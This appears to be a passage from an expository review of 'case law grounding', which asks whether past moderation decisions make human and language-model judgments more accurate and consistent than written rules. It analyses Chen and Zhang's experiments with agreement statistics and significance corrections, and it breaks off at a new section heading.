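# Do past cases make human and language-model decisions more consistent than rules alone?

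## Rules, past cases and two meanings of a consistent decision

Content moderators decide which posts and comments may stay on a website. They usually work from a written list of rules, as do the paid annotators who label text for researchers and the language models that now do some of both jobs. But readers of the same rule often reach different decisions, and some researchers have tried having them work from past cases and the decision recorded for each.

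*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) illustrates its experiment with a comment on Reddit, a site of separately moderated forums. The comment invites readers to "join this Hunter x Hunter roblox game discord" and includes a link. (Hunter x Hunter is a Japanese comic, Roblox is a platform for games that users build, and Discord is a group chat service.) Should the moderators keep the comment or remove it?

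Suppose the forum has a rule against "spam and self-promotion". Anyone deciding from the rule has to settle what those words cover, and the wording allows at least two readings. If "spam" means bulk advertising, the comment stays, because it contains only a single link and nothing in it shows that its writer runs the chat group. But "spam" can also mean any invitation nobody asked for, in which case the comment is removed.

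Now suppose a moderator has two earlier decisions instead of a rule. The forum once removed an invitation to the chat group of another fan-made game. It kept a comment that linked to a developer's official chat after someone had asked where players meet. The new comment answers no question and concerns a fan project, so it is more like the removed one, and she removes it. She can decide this without defining spam, but she has to judge which of the two old comments the new one resembles more. A colleague who thinks the removed comment was objectionable for another reason, such as its tone, could still disagree with her.

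*Rule grounding* means deciding a case from written rules or guidelines. Chen and Zhang call it "constitutional grounding" because they liken a forum's rules to a constitution. *Case grounding* means deciding a new case by comparing it with past cases and their recorded decisions. A past case used this way, together with its decision, is a *precedent*.

### Why readers of one rule disagree

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with H. L. A. Hart's example, a standard one in legal philosophy, of a town council that bans vehicles from the park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, pushchairs, or an ambulance on its way to someone with a heart attack. Hart argued that a word has a settled core of meaning surrounded by a penumbra, where competent speakers can dispute whether the word applies. He called this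 the open texture of language. An official can simply apply the rule to cases in the core, but in the penumbra she has to use discretion and consider what the council was trying to achieve. The chat invitation is in the penumbra of "spam". A longer definition would not remove the penumbra, because the words in the definition would have penumbras of their own.

Rules have other problems besides vague wording. Communities follow unwritten norms, as Chen and Zhang point out, so an outsider with the complete rulebook may still not know enough. Rules can also conflict with each other. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found such conflicts in the principles that the AI company Anthropic has used to train its models. An instruction to be as helpful to the user as possible conflicts with the instructions about safety, and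 one to prefer what is less risky for humanity in the long run can conflict with one about respecting people's independence.

He and colleagues also measured how much readers disagree. They gave five open-weight language models 56 of Anthropic's principles, reworded as rules, and asked whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%. These figures should be discounted somewhat, because one dissenter among five is enough to break unanimity. The researchers also sampled the conversations at random, so the models may often have disagreed about whether a rule about humanity's benefit applied to the conversation at all. That is still a disagreement about how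 to read a rule, but a moderator choosing between "keep" and "remove" under her own forum's rules faces a narrower question.

Adding rules to make decisions more consistent can make a policy harder to apply. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, an earlier paper with nearly the same title, note that newcomers to Wikipedia struggle with its many policy pages, that a leaked set of Facebook's moderation manuals ran to more than 1,400 pages, and that annotators given too many guidelines overlook some of them. A long policy also gives readers more clauses to disagree about. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares the clauses that different models cite for their decisions under the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. For one pair of models, the correlation between their citations was 0.87 on posts where they made the same decision and 0.48 on posts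 where they didn't. A model may cite a clause to justify a decision it would have reached anyway, so these figures cannot establish that the choice of clause came first.

### Where the idea of using past cases comes from

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States face the same trouble with statutes, and they handle it through precedent. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) describes a judge who starts from the rules in statutes or constitutions, looks at how earlier courts applied them to particular facts, extends the pattern to the dispute before her, and gives reasons that later judges will treat as a precedent. The doctrine of *stare decisis*, "stand by what has been decided", obliges her to follow earlier decisions even where she would have preferred another outcome. On Hart's account, decisions about a disputed phrase accumulate and together fix its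 meaning. After rulings on bicycles, pushchairs and ambulances, an official who must decide about a mobility scooter has less discretion than the first official had.

Chen and Zhang argued in 2023 that precedents help different people decide alike because "is this case similar to that one?" is a more constrained question than how to interpret an abstract criterion, which readers can understand in widely different ways. Caputo's 2024 paper describes another reason, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People who could never agree on a principle can often agree on an outcome, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, one moderator may want the chat invitation removed because she dislikes advertising, and another because he worries about children in unsupervised chat groups. Their agreement is sufficient if they need to share only the decision, not the reasons for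 it.

The method is much older than its use on websites. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to casuistry, in which theologians and lawyers between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries reasoned about moral problems from the circumstances of particular cases. Casuistry later got a bad reputation because critics thought a skilled reasoner could use it to manipulate the outcome. Computer scientists have since adopted a related method called *case-based reasoning*. In Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza's standard account, a program retrieves a similar past problem, reuses its solution, revises the solution if it fails, and retains the result for future problems.

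The critics of casuistry had a point that also applies to comments, since any two are alike in some respects and unlike in others. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, note that legal theorists think the hard part of following precedent is deciding which features make two cases relevantly similar. Caputo (2026) adds that several readings may fit the precedents equally well, and that a judge then falls back on justice, policy or principle, which people disagree about. So past cases might reduce disagreement, or they might only move it from the meaning of "spam" to the meaning of "similar", and we can't tell which by argument alone.

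### Case law grounding, step by step

Chen and Zhang turned the idea into a procedure that one can test, and named it *case law grounding* (CLG). It has three steps.

A computer first *retrieves* past cases that may be relevant to the new one. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The closeness of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. This cosine is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The computer ranks all past cases by closeness to the new one and retrieves the top *k*. This number, called the retrieval window, was 15 in the 2025 experiments.

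Closeness of this kind is a rough guide to which past cases are useful. The embedding reflects everything about a text, so, as Chen and Zhang concede, a past case may rank high because it mentions the same name or place, while a more instructive case with different surface details ranks low. For the chat invitation, the closest cases could easily include harmless remarks about the Hunter x Hunter comic. In 2023, Chen and Zhang proposed letting users steer the ranking towards the features that matter, but the version they tested ranked cases by closeness alone.

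The decision-maker, a person or a language model, therefore has to *select*, marking each retrieved case as "precedent" or "doesn't apply". A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support deciding the new case the same way. It doesn't apply if it differs in some critical respect, so that the argument for the old decision would not carry over. The new case may still have the same outcome. Chen and Zhang give the example of a legal case about a minor compared with one about an adult, where the argument may differ but the result may be the same. The decision-maker doesn't have to write down why a case does or does not apply, which keeps the work short.

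A weakness of this step is that a decision-maker who has already made up her mind could mark whichever cases support her decision, which was the old complaint against casuistry. Marking a case as a precedent means endorsing it as support for a particular outcome, and Chen and Zhang's prompt shows the language model the old decision next to the old comment.

The last step *derives* the decision without any judgment. The computer adopts the most common decision among the marked cases. If the moderator marked seven past comments, five of them removed and two kept, the computer removes the new comment. In a tie, it uses the decision from the marked case closest to the new one. If she marked nothing, it uses the decision from the closest retrieved case. Ratings work the same way. In a task where people scored the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5, marked cases with scores of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would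 yield a 2, although their average is above 3. The decision-maker cannot override the result, a design known as binding precedent.

The person or model therefore only strikes out cases that don't apply. Someone who marked all fifteen as precedents would turn CLG into a *nearest-neighbour baseline*, which copies the majority decision of the most similar past cases without checking whether they apply. Some systems omit the striking-out step on purpose. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system built at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, in which each retrieved case counts as a vote for its own label if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that case beforehand. No model weighs the cases after retrieval, and a post for which no case reaches its threshold goes to a human. CLG is worth its extra labour only if selecting cases improves on such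 a vote.

### Accuracy, agreement and self-consistency

"Consistent" can mean that a decision matches what the community wants, or that decision-makers agree with one another. The experiments measure these separately.

*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that match a *reference decision*, the one a study treats as correct. Chen and Zhang, like many others in the field, also call this alignment. *Agreement* is how often different decision-makers decide the same case the same way. Measuring it doesn't require a reference decision.

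*Self-consistency* is how often a decision-maker gives the same answer when it sees the same case again. Lu and colleagues warn that a model working from rules may judge identical content differently on repeated runs with an identical prompt. If a model removes a borderline comment on 70% of its runs, two independent runs will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so even a perfect copy of the model would often disagree with it. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, use the term more broadly, for a judge that reaches the same verdict on a text and on its translations or paraphrases, which is a harder test.

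Raw agreement flatters everybody, because some of it comes free. Two people who toss coins between "keep" and "remove" will agree on half of all cases. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure when several people decide each case, takes the free part out:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of decision-makers who gave the same answer, averaged over the cases. Chance agreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the whole study match, calculated by squaring each answer's share of the total and adding the squares. Kappa is 1 if everyone agrees on every case, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

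Five people form ten pairs. Suppose they split 3–2 on every case and use "keep" and "remove" equally often over the whole study. The three who agree form three matching pairs and the other two form one, so observed agreement is 4/10, or 0.4. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so kappa is (0.4 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2. If one person per case switches sides to make the split 4–1, and chance agreement stays at 0.5, six pairs match and kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = +0.2.

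| Split on every case | Matching pairs out of 10 | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4–1 | 6 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 5–0 | 10 | 1.0 | +1.0 |

When five people choose between two answers that are equally common overall, kappa cannot fall below −0.2, its value if every case splits 3–2, the most even split possible. Five people tossing coins would average zero over many cases, because some cases would split 4–1 or 5–0 by luck. Low values also occur in practice. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, human annotators reviewed posts on which models had disagreed and reached only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters.

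The correction for chance matters most when one answer dominates. If two people each answer "safe" at random nine times in ten, they will agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six language models judge a chatbot's replies to requests for things like financial advice or a hiring decision. Pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time on whether the English replies were safe, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was −0.04. The correction can also be too harsh. The judges agreed 99.8% of the time on whether the replies were refusals, but alpha was only 0.40 because almost none were. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore report both numbers, and a study that gives only one is hard to interpret.

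Agreement and accuracy can differ widely. Two moderators who each match the reference decision on 70% of cases will agree on every case if they make the same mistakes, but on only 40% if their mistakes never coincide. Five moderators who share one mistaken idea of what "spam" means will have a perfect kappa while they remove comments that the community wanted to keep. CLG can also produce agreement without insight. If moderators removed fourteen of the fifteen retrieved comments, almost any selection from them yields "remove", so people who read the cases quite differently will seem to share the same view.

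Accuracy has a weakness too, because it depends on the reference decisions it is measured against. For Reddit comments, Chen and Zhang used the forum moderators' actual decisions as the reference, and each of these may reflect only one moderator's judgment at the time. If another moderator would have kept the chat invitation, a participant who keeps it has made no mistake by the forum's standards, but the study still counts it as one. Other tasks have steadier references. The 2023 paper used community votes on who was at fault in a personal conflict, and the toxicity task used a group's average rating. In all of these tasks, though, the precedents and the reference decisions come from the same source. If a forum's moderators habitually remove every Discord link, whatever the rules say, both the precedents and the reference decisions will reflect that habit, and people who see the precedents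 will score better for reproducing it. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the habit is a norm of the community or a lapse from its norms, which the accuracy score does not show.

### The comparison an experiment needs

To test whether past cases do better than rules, an experimenter should have the same decision-makers, or people randomly assigned from the same pool, decide the same new cases with rules in one arm and precedents in the other, and keep everything else the same. Chen and Zhang partly did this by using the same screen for both arms, with the new comment on the left and either the guidelines or the retrieved cases on the right. But people in the rule arm gave their own final decision, while in the case arm the computer derived it from their markings, so the arms differ in how the decision is made as well as in what people read.

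Replacing rules with cases is also a different experiment from adding cases to rules, and a working forum would more likely add them. In Mazzoni and Failla's tests of automated moderators, a model receives the written rules, five retrieved precedents, both, or neither. When the task is to name the rule that a comment breaks, retrieved cases can narrow the candidates to the few rules that similar comments broke, which makes the answer easier to guess. To isolate what the precedents themselves contribute, Mazzoni and Failla compare rules alone with rules plus precedents while the model chooses from the full list of rules in both conditions.

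An experiment that compares rules alone with rules plus past cases should design the rules-only condition as carefully as the other. He and colleagues reduced disagreement among their five model judges without showing them any past cases, by telling all five to read a rule in the same way, for instance narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. Most of these instructions helped on some rules, but few helped on all of them. If an experiment compares well-chosen precedents with a bare list of forum rules, better instructions for reading the rules may therefore have produced the same gain as the precedents.

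## Experiments with crowd workers and community members

Chen and Zhang have run two experiments comparing rules with precedents on people. Their 2023 paper reports one with paid crowd workers, who were not selected for knowing the communities whose decisions they had to match. The 2025 version replaces it with a new experiment in which some participants were members of the forums concerned. The two papers share a name and a procedure, so their figures are easy to confuse, but the participants, the cases and one of the tasks are different.

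### Crowd workers on deliberately hard cases

In 2023, Chen and Zhang hired 156 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They accepted only workers with at least 100 approved jobs and an approval rating of 90% or more. Each worker earned $2 for a tutorial and $6 for judging six cases.

One task was to make moral judgments about posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community votes. Chen and Zhang used only posts that the community had judged "asshole" or "not the asshole", leaving out those with the forum's other verdicts, that everyone or no one was at fault. They cut long posts to ten sentences, so workers may sometimes have lacked a detail that decided the community's vote on the full story, though this was equally true with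 rules and with precedents.

The other task was moderation. Workers read a comment from one of many Reddit forums and decided whether to keep or remove it. The reference decision was the one the forum's moderators had made.

Each task had 48 cases, split into eight batches of six. Five workers judged each batch with the community's written guidelines and five others judged it with retrieved precedents, so each condition produced 240 decisions per task.

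Copying the closest past decisions often works, and Chen and Zhang feared that a random sample would contain mostly cases where it does. They therefore picked cases on which this nearest-neighbour baseline scored no better than 50%, whether it copied the single closest case or the majority of the ten closest. A worker who followed the retrieved decisions would do about as well as chance. This makes the test hard for precedents, so a gain over written rules is stronger evidence that precedents help. But the test cannot show that people beat the baseline, because Chen and Zhang chose cases on which the baseline did badly. It also cannot show how large the gain would be on the ordinary mix of comments that a forum receives.

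| 2023 task | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy with precedents | p | Median kappa with rules | Median kappa with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts | 49.6% | 59.2% | 0.063 | −0.132 | 0.131 |
| Comment removal | 50.8% | 61.7% | 0.027 | −0.105 | 0.328 |

The percentages correspond to 119 correct verdicts out of 240 with rules and 142 with precedents, and to 122 correct moderation decisions with rules and 148 with precedents. On average, a worker with precedents got about 0.6 more of her six cases right than a worker with rules.

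The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if rules and precedents worked equally well. Of the two results, only the moderation one is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The 2025 experiment did not test moral verdicts, so the evidence that precedents bring people's moral verdicts closer to a community's is a single result that could plausibly be due to chance.

Workers with rules did no better than chance on either task. The guidelines may be of little use to outsiders on hard cases, or many workers may not have been paying attention, in which case their score is weak evidence about rules. There is some reason to suspect inattention, because Chen and Zhang moved to another platform in 2025, citing recent concerns about the quality of Mechanical Turk work. But inattention would have hurt the workers with precedents too, and they still scored about 60% on cases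 where blind copying scores 50% at most, so at least some of them must have been reading.

### What the agreement figures mean

The kappas rose by more than the accuracies did. If the two possible answers were equally common, a kappa of −0.132 would mean that two workers judging the same conflict agreed about 43% of the time, and a kappa of 0.131 would mean that they agreed about 57% of the time. For comment removal, agreement would rise from about 45% to 66% with precedents.

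Guessing is enough to explain a negative kappa, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that rules made people disagree systematically. If five people guess on six cases, their kappa will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The reported figures are medians, presumably over the eight batches of each task, and Chen and Zhang give no significance test for them. But the rise with precedents is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

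The rise in agreement may not reflect a shared understanding of the cases. Suppose the computer retrieves ten past comments, of which moderators removed seven, and two careless workers each mark five at random. The majority decision among five random comments will be "remove" about 92% of the time, so the two workers will match on about 85% of such comments without having read anything. If they instead chose directly between "keep" and "remove" at random, they would match on only half. Participants who mark nothing will also tend to agree, because in the 2025 paper Chen and Zhang give them the majority decision of all the retrieved cases.

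Such careless marking would leave accuracy near 50% on the 2023 cases, so it cannot explain the accuracy gains. It could explain part of the gain in kappa, and the workers' markings suggest that it does, because agreement about which precedents applied was below zero on both tasks, at −0.042 for moral verdicts and −0.067 for moderation. (For the workers with guidelines, agreement about which rules applied was even lower, at −0.128 and −0.097.) The same workers also gave their own decisions after marking the cases, and Chen and Zhang found much less agreement among those than among the derived decisions.

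A more favourable reading is that people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the grounds for it, as Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements suggests. Chen and Zhang also point out that workers had no common standard for when a rule counts as "applicable", and that it is harder to agree on a long list of separate markings than on one decision. But Sunstein had in mind people who each have a reason for the outcome, and the markings do not show whether these workers had one.

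The 2023 kappas may not be typical of written rules. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) had Arab annotators judge Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted during the Palestine-Israel conflict. They reached a kappa of 0.522 when they applied Facebook's written standards and 0.366 when they went by personal opinion, so the rules seem to have helped compared with no guidance. Chen and Zhang had no group without guidance, so their experiment shows that precedents did better than rules but not whether the rules helped.

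Agreement also depends on how difficult the cases are. When two annotators labelled Bluesky posts for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, they agreed on every post in the set chosen as safe, but disagreed on 163 of the posts that Bluesky had moderated and on another 120 that came close. Chen and Zhang's 48 cases presumably resemble these harder posts. The Bluesky annotators could also discuss their disagreements, an option Chen and Zhang did not give their workers. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample, settled 21 of them by discussion, and rewrote the guidelines as they went.

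### Members of three forums and two groups of raters

For the 2025 experiment, Chen and Zhang wanted people who knew the communities, so they advertised on r/Games (video games), r/Coronavirus (the science of Covid-19) and r/AmItheAsshole. They recruited 35 people who frequented these forums. Each participant decided whether to keep or remove each of ten comments from one forum.

For r/AmItheAsshole, participants in the 2025 experiment therefore also judged whether a comment could stay on the forum, not who was at fault in a conflict. The 2023 and 2025 results for this forum measure different things, so the weak 2025 result is not evidence about moral verdicts.

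Chen and Zhang looked for fairly large forums in which moderators had kept and removed similar numbers of comments, rather than again selecting cases on which the baseline fails, as in 2023. They shuffled each forum's comments and split them into two sets of about 100, one for precedents and the other for new cases. Because the split was random, some of the "past" decisions may have been made after the decisions they helped to predict, which could not happen on a working forum.

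The second task used 60 crowd workers from Prolific, who rated social media posts from 1 ("not at all toxic") to 5 ("extremely toxic"). Earlier research had found that people who often see toxic posts rate them as less toxic, and that people who have been targets rate them as more toxic. Chen and Zhang therefore matched workers to groups of earlier raters by these two experiences. They planned one group that had often seen toxic posts without being a target, one that had both seen them and been a target, and one with neither experience, but no worker fit the third. The reference decision for a post was the rating given by the matching group of earlier raters.

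| 2025 group | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy with precedents | Gain in points | Kappa with rules | Kappa with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 73.3% | 89.3% | 16.0 | 0.139 | 0.737 |
| r/Coronavirus | 66.7% | 90.0% | 23.3 | 0.07 | 0.489 |
| r/AmItheAsshole (comment removal) | 68.9% | 72.2% | 3.3 | 0.346 | 0.605 |
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 56.0% | 72.1% | 16.1 | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |
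| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 29.3% | 49.0% | 19.7 | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

Forum members with rules matched the moderators far more often than the crowd workers of 2023 did. The two figures are not comparable, because the 2023 cases were deliberately harder. The difference is therefore not evidence that the members' knowledge of the forums helped.

On r/AmItheAsshole, members who used precedents agreed with each other much more than members who used rules did, but their decisions were hardly any closer to the moderators' decisions.

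On the toxicity task, by contrast, accuracy rose in both groups, but agreement showed no consistent change. Chen and Zhang suggest that shared norms help members of a forum use precedents in the same way, and that people who merely gave the same survey answers lack such norms. But the Mechanical Turk workers in the 2023 experiment had no forum in common either, and their agreement rose on both tasks.

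A simpler explanation is the rating scale. With only two possible decisions, people who mark somewhat different precedents will usually still get the same majority. With five levels, marking one more case can easily change the most common rating from 2 to 3, and Fleiss' kappa counts the difference between 2 and 3 as the same disagreement as the difference between 1 and 5. Asking survey-matched groups for a yes-or-no judgment of toxicity could help decide between the two explanations, but Chen and Zhang did not do this.

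The choice of toxicity posts also favours precedents, because they took the posts on which earlier raters agreed within their group but differed most from the other groups. A rater cannot learn from general guidelines on toxicity how people with her history differ from everyone else, unless someone writes separate guidelines for each group. The precedents did contain this information, because both groups saw the same past posts, each with its own group's ratings. So the gains of 16 and 20 points show that precedents can convey a group's particular taste where general rules leave it out. Precedents would have less to convey on posts that all groups rate alike.

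The two conditions also required different amounts of work for the same base pay. Participants with precedents had to classify fifteen past cases for each of ten new ones, or 150 in all, while participants with rules read one list of guidelines and ticked the ones they used. Seeing 150 decisions by a forum's moderators teaches participants something about how they moderate, and the task may also have forced participants to work more carefully. If so, the gain is real, but a rules condition with an equally demanding exercise might have produced some of it too.

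### How much the five p-values can bear

The samples behind the table are small. Chen and Zhang aimed for three people per batch in each condition, and they found enough participants for three batches of comments from r/AmItheAsshole, two from r/Games and one from r/Coronavirus. The largest gain in the experiment, 23.3 points on r/Coronavirus, therefore comes from only ten comments. If three people judged each comment as planned, 27 of 30 decisions were correct with precedents and 20 of 30 with rules. One careless person could also distort the kappas for this forum, because three people form only three pairs and each person belongs to two of them.

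Chen and Zhang compared rules with precedents using a paired t-test in each of five groups, and report a significant difference in every group except r/AmItheAsshole. The p-values are 0.010, 0.019, 0.029, 0.045 and 0.721. Running five tests makes a false positive more likely than running one. If precedents made no difference in any group and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

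Holm's correction deals with this. One sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. (If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, one raises it to match, which isn't necessary here.) The correction is routine in this field. For example, *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tests of how precedents affect language models.

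| p-value | Multiplied by | Holm-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 5 | 0.050 |
| 0.019 | 4 | 0.076 |
| 0.029 | 3 | 0.087 |
| 0.045 | 2 | 0.090 |
| 0.721 | 1 | 0.721 |

None of the adjusted p-values is below 0.05. The smallest is exactly 0.05, but its unrounded value could be on either side of the threshold, because a reported 0.010 could be anything from 0.0095 to 0.0105, which puts the adjusted value between 0.0475 and 0.0525. The two accuracy tests from 2023 are also above 0.05 after adjustment, since 0.027 becomes 0.054 and 0.063 stays the same.

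Precedents very probably raised accuracy in at least one of these five groups, but we can't say with confidence which. All five differences are in the same direction, and four of the p-values are small. Fisher's method, which combines several p-values into one, gives about 0.0006 for the five together. That figure is somewhat too low because the two toxicity groups rated the same posts, so their tests are not fully independent. Holm's correction is for deciding which particular groups show an effect, and there is too little data for that.

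Neither analysis accounts for random variation in both people and cases. In 2023 Chen and Zhang calculated an accuracy for each worker and compared the 40 workers in one condition with the 40 in the other, which accounts only for variation among workers and treats the 48 cases as fixed. The paired tests of 2025 apparently compare the two conditions case by case, which accounts only for variation among cases. The r/Coronavirus comparison involved six people, three in each condition. If one of the three with rules was careless, or one of the three with precedents was a regular reader who knew the moderators' habits well, the resulting difference would appear in a test across comments as an effect of the precedents. A statistical model that treats both participants and cases as random samples would give wider margins of error, and would probably weaken the results further.

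### The exception at r/AmItheAsshole

Chen and Zhang attribute the small gain at r/AmItheAsshole to the community's permissiveness, but they don't test this explanation. Members who used rules there scored 68.9%, between the scores for r/Coronavirus and r/Games, so an unusually high score with rules doesn't explain the small gain. Members who used precedents scored only 72.2%, compared with about 90% in the other two forums. Permissiveness might make precedents less useful if moderators let many rude comments stand but remove a few that look much the same, because the most similar past comments would then be a poor guide to the next decision.

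But this forum may not be an exception. The gain of 3.3 points comes from only 30 comments and has a p-value of 0.721. If the test compared the conditions comment by comment, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 22, a range that includes the 16-point gain in r/Games. On this forum's whole evaluation set, a language model scored about 13 points higher with precedents than with rules, which also suggests that the precedents were informative. The human result seems too imprecise to show whether precedents help there.

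### Whose decisions count as correct

The reference decisions for the forums came from moderators, while the participants were ordinary members. When a member of r/Games reads the rules and disagrees with the moderators on more than a quarter of the comments, she may have misread the rules, or the moderators may not follow them. Moderators also disagree with one another. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that picks out contested cases for review by a panel of moderators. The paper builds on two earlier studies that found such disagreements common even in communities that take steps to prevent them.

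Scores of around 90% for r/Games and r/Coronavirus show that the moderators' decisions there, at least for the few comments tested, had a pattern that members could learn from examples, but not that members approve of it. The annotators in *Who Should Set the Standards?* agreed fairly well with each other about Facebook's rules and concluded that most of the deletions they reviewed were wrong. If Facebook's past deletions had been binding precedents, the annotators would probably have scored higher by reproducing decisions they considered mistaken.

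Researchers could test this by asking a panel of members to discuss and decide each comment, then scoring both conditions against the panel's decisions as well as the moderators'. If precedents improved accuracy only when measured against the moderators' decisions, members would be learning the moderators' habits.

### The search for a replication

No independent team seems to have repeated either human experiment. Chen and Zhang's second experiment partially replicates their first, since precedents again improved accuracy on Reddit moderation. But they changed the participants, the selection of cases and the program that measures similarity, so the two results support the claim that precedents improve accuracy but don't establish by how much.

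Later work that builds on the idea has mostly tested language models. Yao and colleagues cite Chen and Zhang's finding and test seven models on refund and warranty requests. Mazzoni and Failla likewise test only automated moderators.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) is the nearest independent experiment with people, and it tested the effect of adding examples to instructions. Crowd workers labelled images in six tasks. Some got no examples, some got randomly chosen ones, and some got ones that were ambiguous under the instructions. Workers with examples almost always labelled more accurately than workers without, and the ambiguous examples helped more than the random ones. This fits the view that past decisions are most useful where the rule is unclear.

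However, these examples were part of the instructions. Nobody retrieved new ones to match each image, and workers were not required to follow them. Workers who saw only a short label naming an ambiguous concept also did better than those who saw the label with an example image, which goes against the idea that concrete cases are what helps. For some tasks, then, it may be enough to write a better rule that tells people which kind of case is unclear and how to treat it.

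## Does seeing past cases help, or only being bound by them?

Case law grounding shows people past decisions and also binds them to the decision their markings produce. Its gains over written rules could come from either part. Showing a forum's moderators some old decisions and then letting them decide could be enough if reading cases teaches people what a community wants, but it would achieve little if the gains come from taking the final decision out of people's hands.

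Both of Chen and Zhang's experiments allow a comparison between being bound by past cases and only seeing them. Participants marked the retrieved cases, and the computer derived a *bound* answer to the new case from their markings. After marking, participants also gave their own *free* answer, which did not have to follow those precedents. Differences in skill between the rules arm and the case arm cannot distort this comparison, because the same people gave both answers.

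### Crowd workers did better when bound

The results for the 2023 crowd workers fit into a small grid. The grid also includes copying the nearest past cases, because this effectively lets those cases bind the decision without anyone reading them.

| 2023 condition | Someone read past cases | Past cases fixed the decision | Accuracy, moral verdicts | Accuracy, comment removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
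| Written rules | no | no | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Free answer | yes | no | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| Copying the nearest cases | no | yes | 50% at most | 50% at most |
| Bound answer | yes | yes | 59.2% | 61.7% |

On comment removal, workers who had just read relevant past decisions got 115 of 240 free answers right, slightly fewer than other workers did with rules. The bound answers, which a computer worked out from the same workers' markings, were right 148 times. On moral verdicts, free answers did better than answers under rules but worse than bound answers, with 129 right against 142 for bound answers. Free answers also agreed with each other less. Chen and Zhang conclude that showing people past cases as examples isn't enough, and that binding helps because it leaves less room for each person to apply the cases in their own way.

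The totals allow a rough check on whether the gap between bound and free answers could be luck. McNemar's test compares paired answers from the same people, using only the pairs where exactly one answer is right. On comment removal there were at most 217 such pairs, so the 33-answer gap has a p-value of at most about 0.025. On moral verdicts the gap is only 13 answers, and the p-value could be anywhere from below 0.001 to 0.37. The test treats all 240 answers as independent, but each worker gave six, so the true p-values are probably somewhat higher. The advantage of binding looks real for comment removal but is uncertain for moral verdicts.

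The gap also bears on the old complaint against casuistry that people decide first and then pick precedents that suit them. Workers who did that would give the same answer whether bound or free. In at least 33 of the 240 judgments on comment removal (14%), the free answer contradicted most of the precedents the worker had just marked. This suggests that some workers were not choosing precedents to fit a decision, though careless clicking would also produce such contradictions.

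### Members of one forum did better when free

In 2025 Chen and Zhang compared the free answers with rule grounding in each of their five groups. They found no significant difference for the two groups of toxicity raters (p = 0.635 and 0.360), r/Coronavirus (p = 0.458) or r/Games (p = 0.266). These are the same four groups in which the bound answers had beaten rules.

In r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, free answers were 20.0 points more accurate than decisions made from the rules (p = 0.020), while bound answers were only 3.3 points more accurate. If three members judged each of the 30 comments as planned, 62 of 90 decisions were correct with rules, 65 when bound and 80 when free. The gap between bound and free answers then has a p-value of at most 0.011 by McNemar's test, again generously assuming that all 90 answers are independent. So binding seems to have helped outsiders on deliberately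 hard comments from many forums, but hurt the regulars of this one.

Chen and Zhang suggest that the comments themselves are the reason. People on r/AmItheAsshole discuss personal conflicts, and some comments are long and detailed, which makes the retrieval program more likely to find a superficial match. Even a relevant past comment may have been removed for a detail that the new one lacks. A member who is free to decide can discount that detail, but one who is bound can only drop the whole case or accept its outcome. The explanation is plausible but untested; comparing long and short comments within the forum would be one way to test it. The result is also less secure than its p-value suggests, because that p-value is the smallest of five and rises to 0.10 after Holm's correction.

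The other four p-values don't rule out that the cases helped free answers, either. On r/Games, the bound answers' gain of 16 points had a p-value of 0.029, which over 20 comments implies a standard error of about 7 points. If the free answers varied as much, their p-value of 0.266 corresponds to a difference of about 8 points from the rules arm. If that difference was a gain, its margin of error would run from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 22, which includes both no effect and the full 16 points gained with binding. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.0006 for the five bound comparisons and about 0.13 for the five free ones. The evidence that merely showing people past decisions helps is therefore weaker than the evidence for binding them, but the 2025 experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from showing alone.

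### Binding can create agreement without judgment

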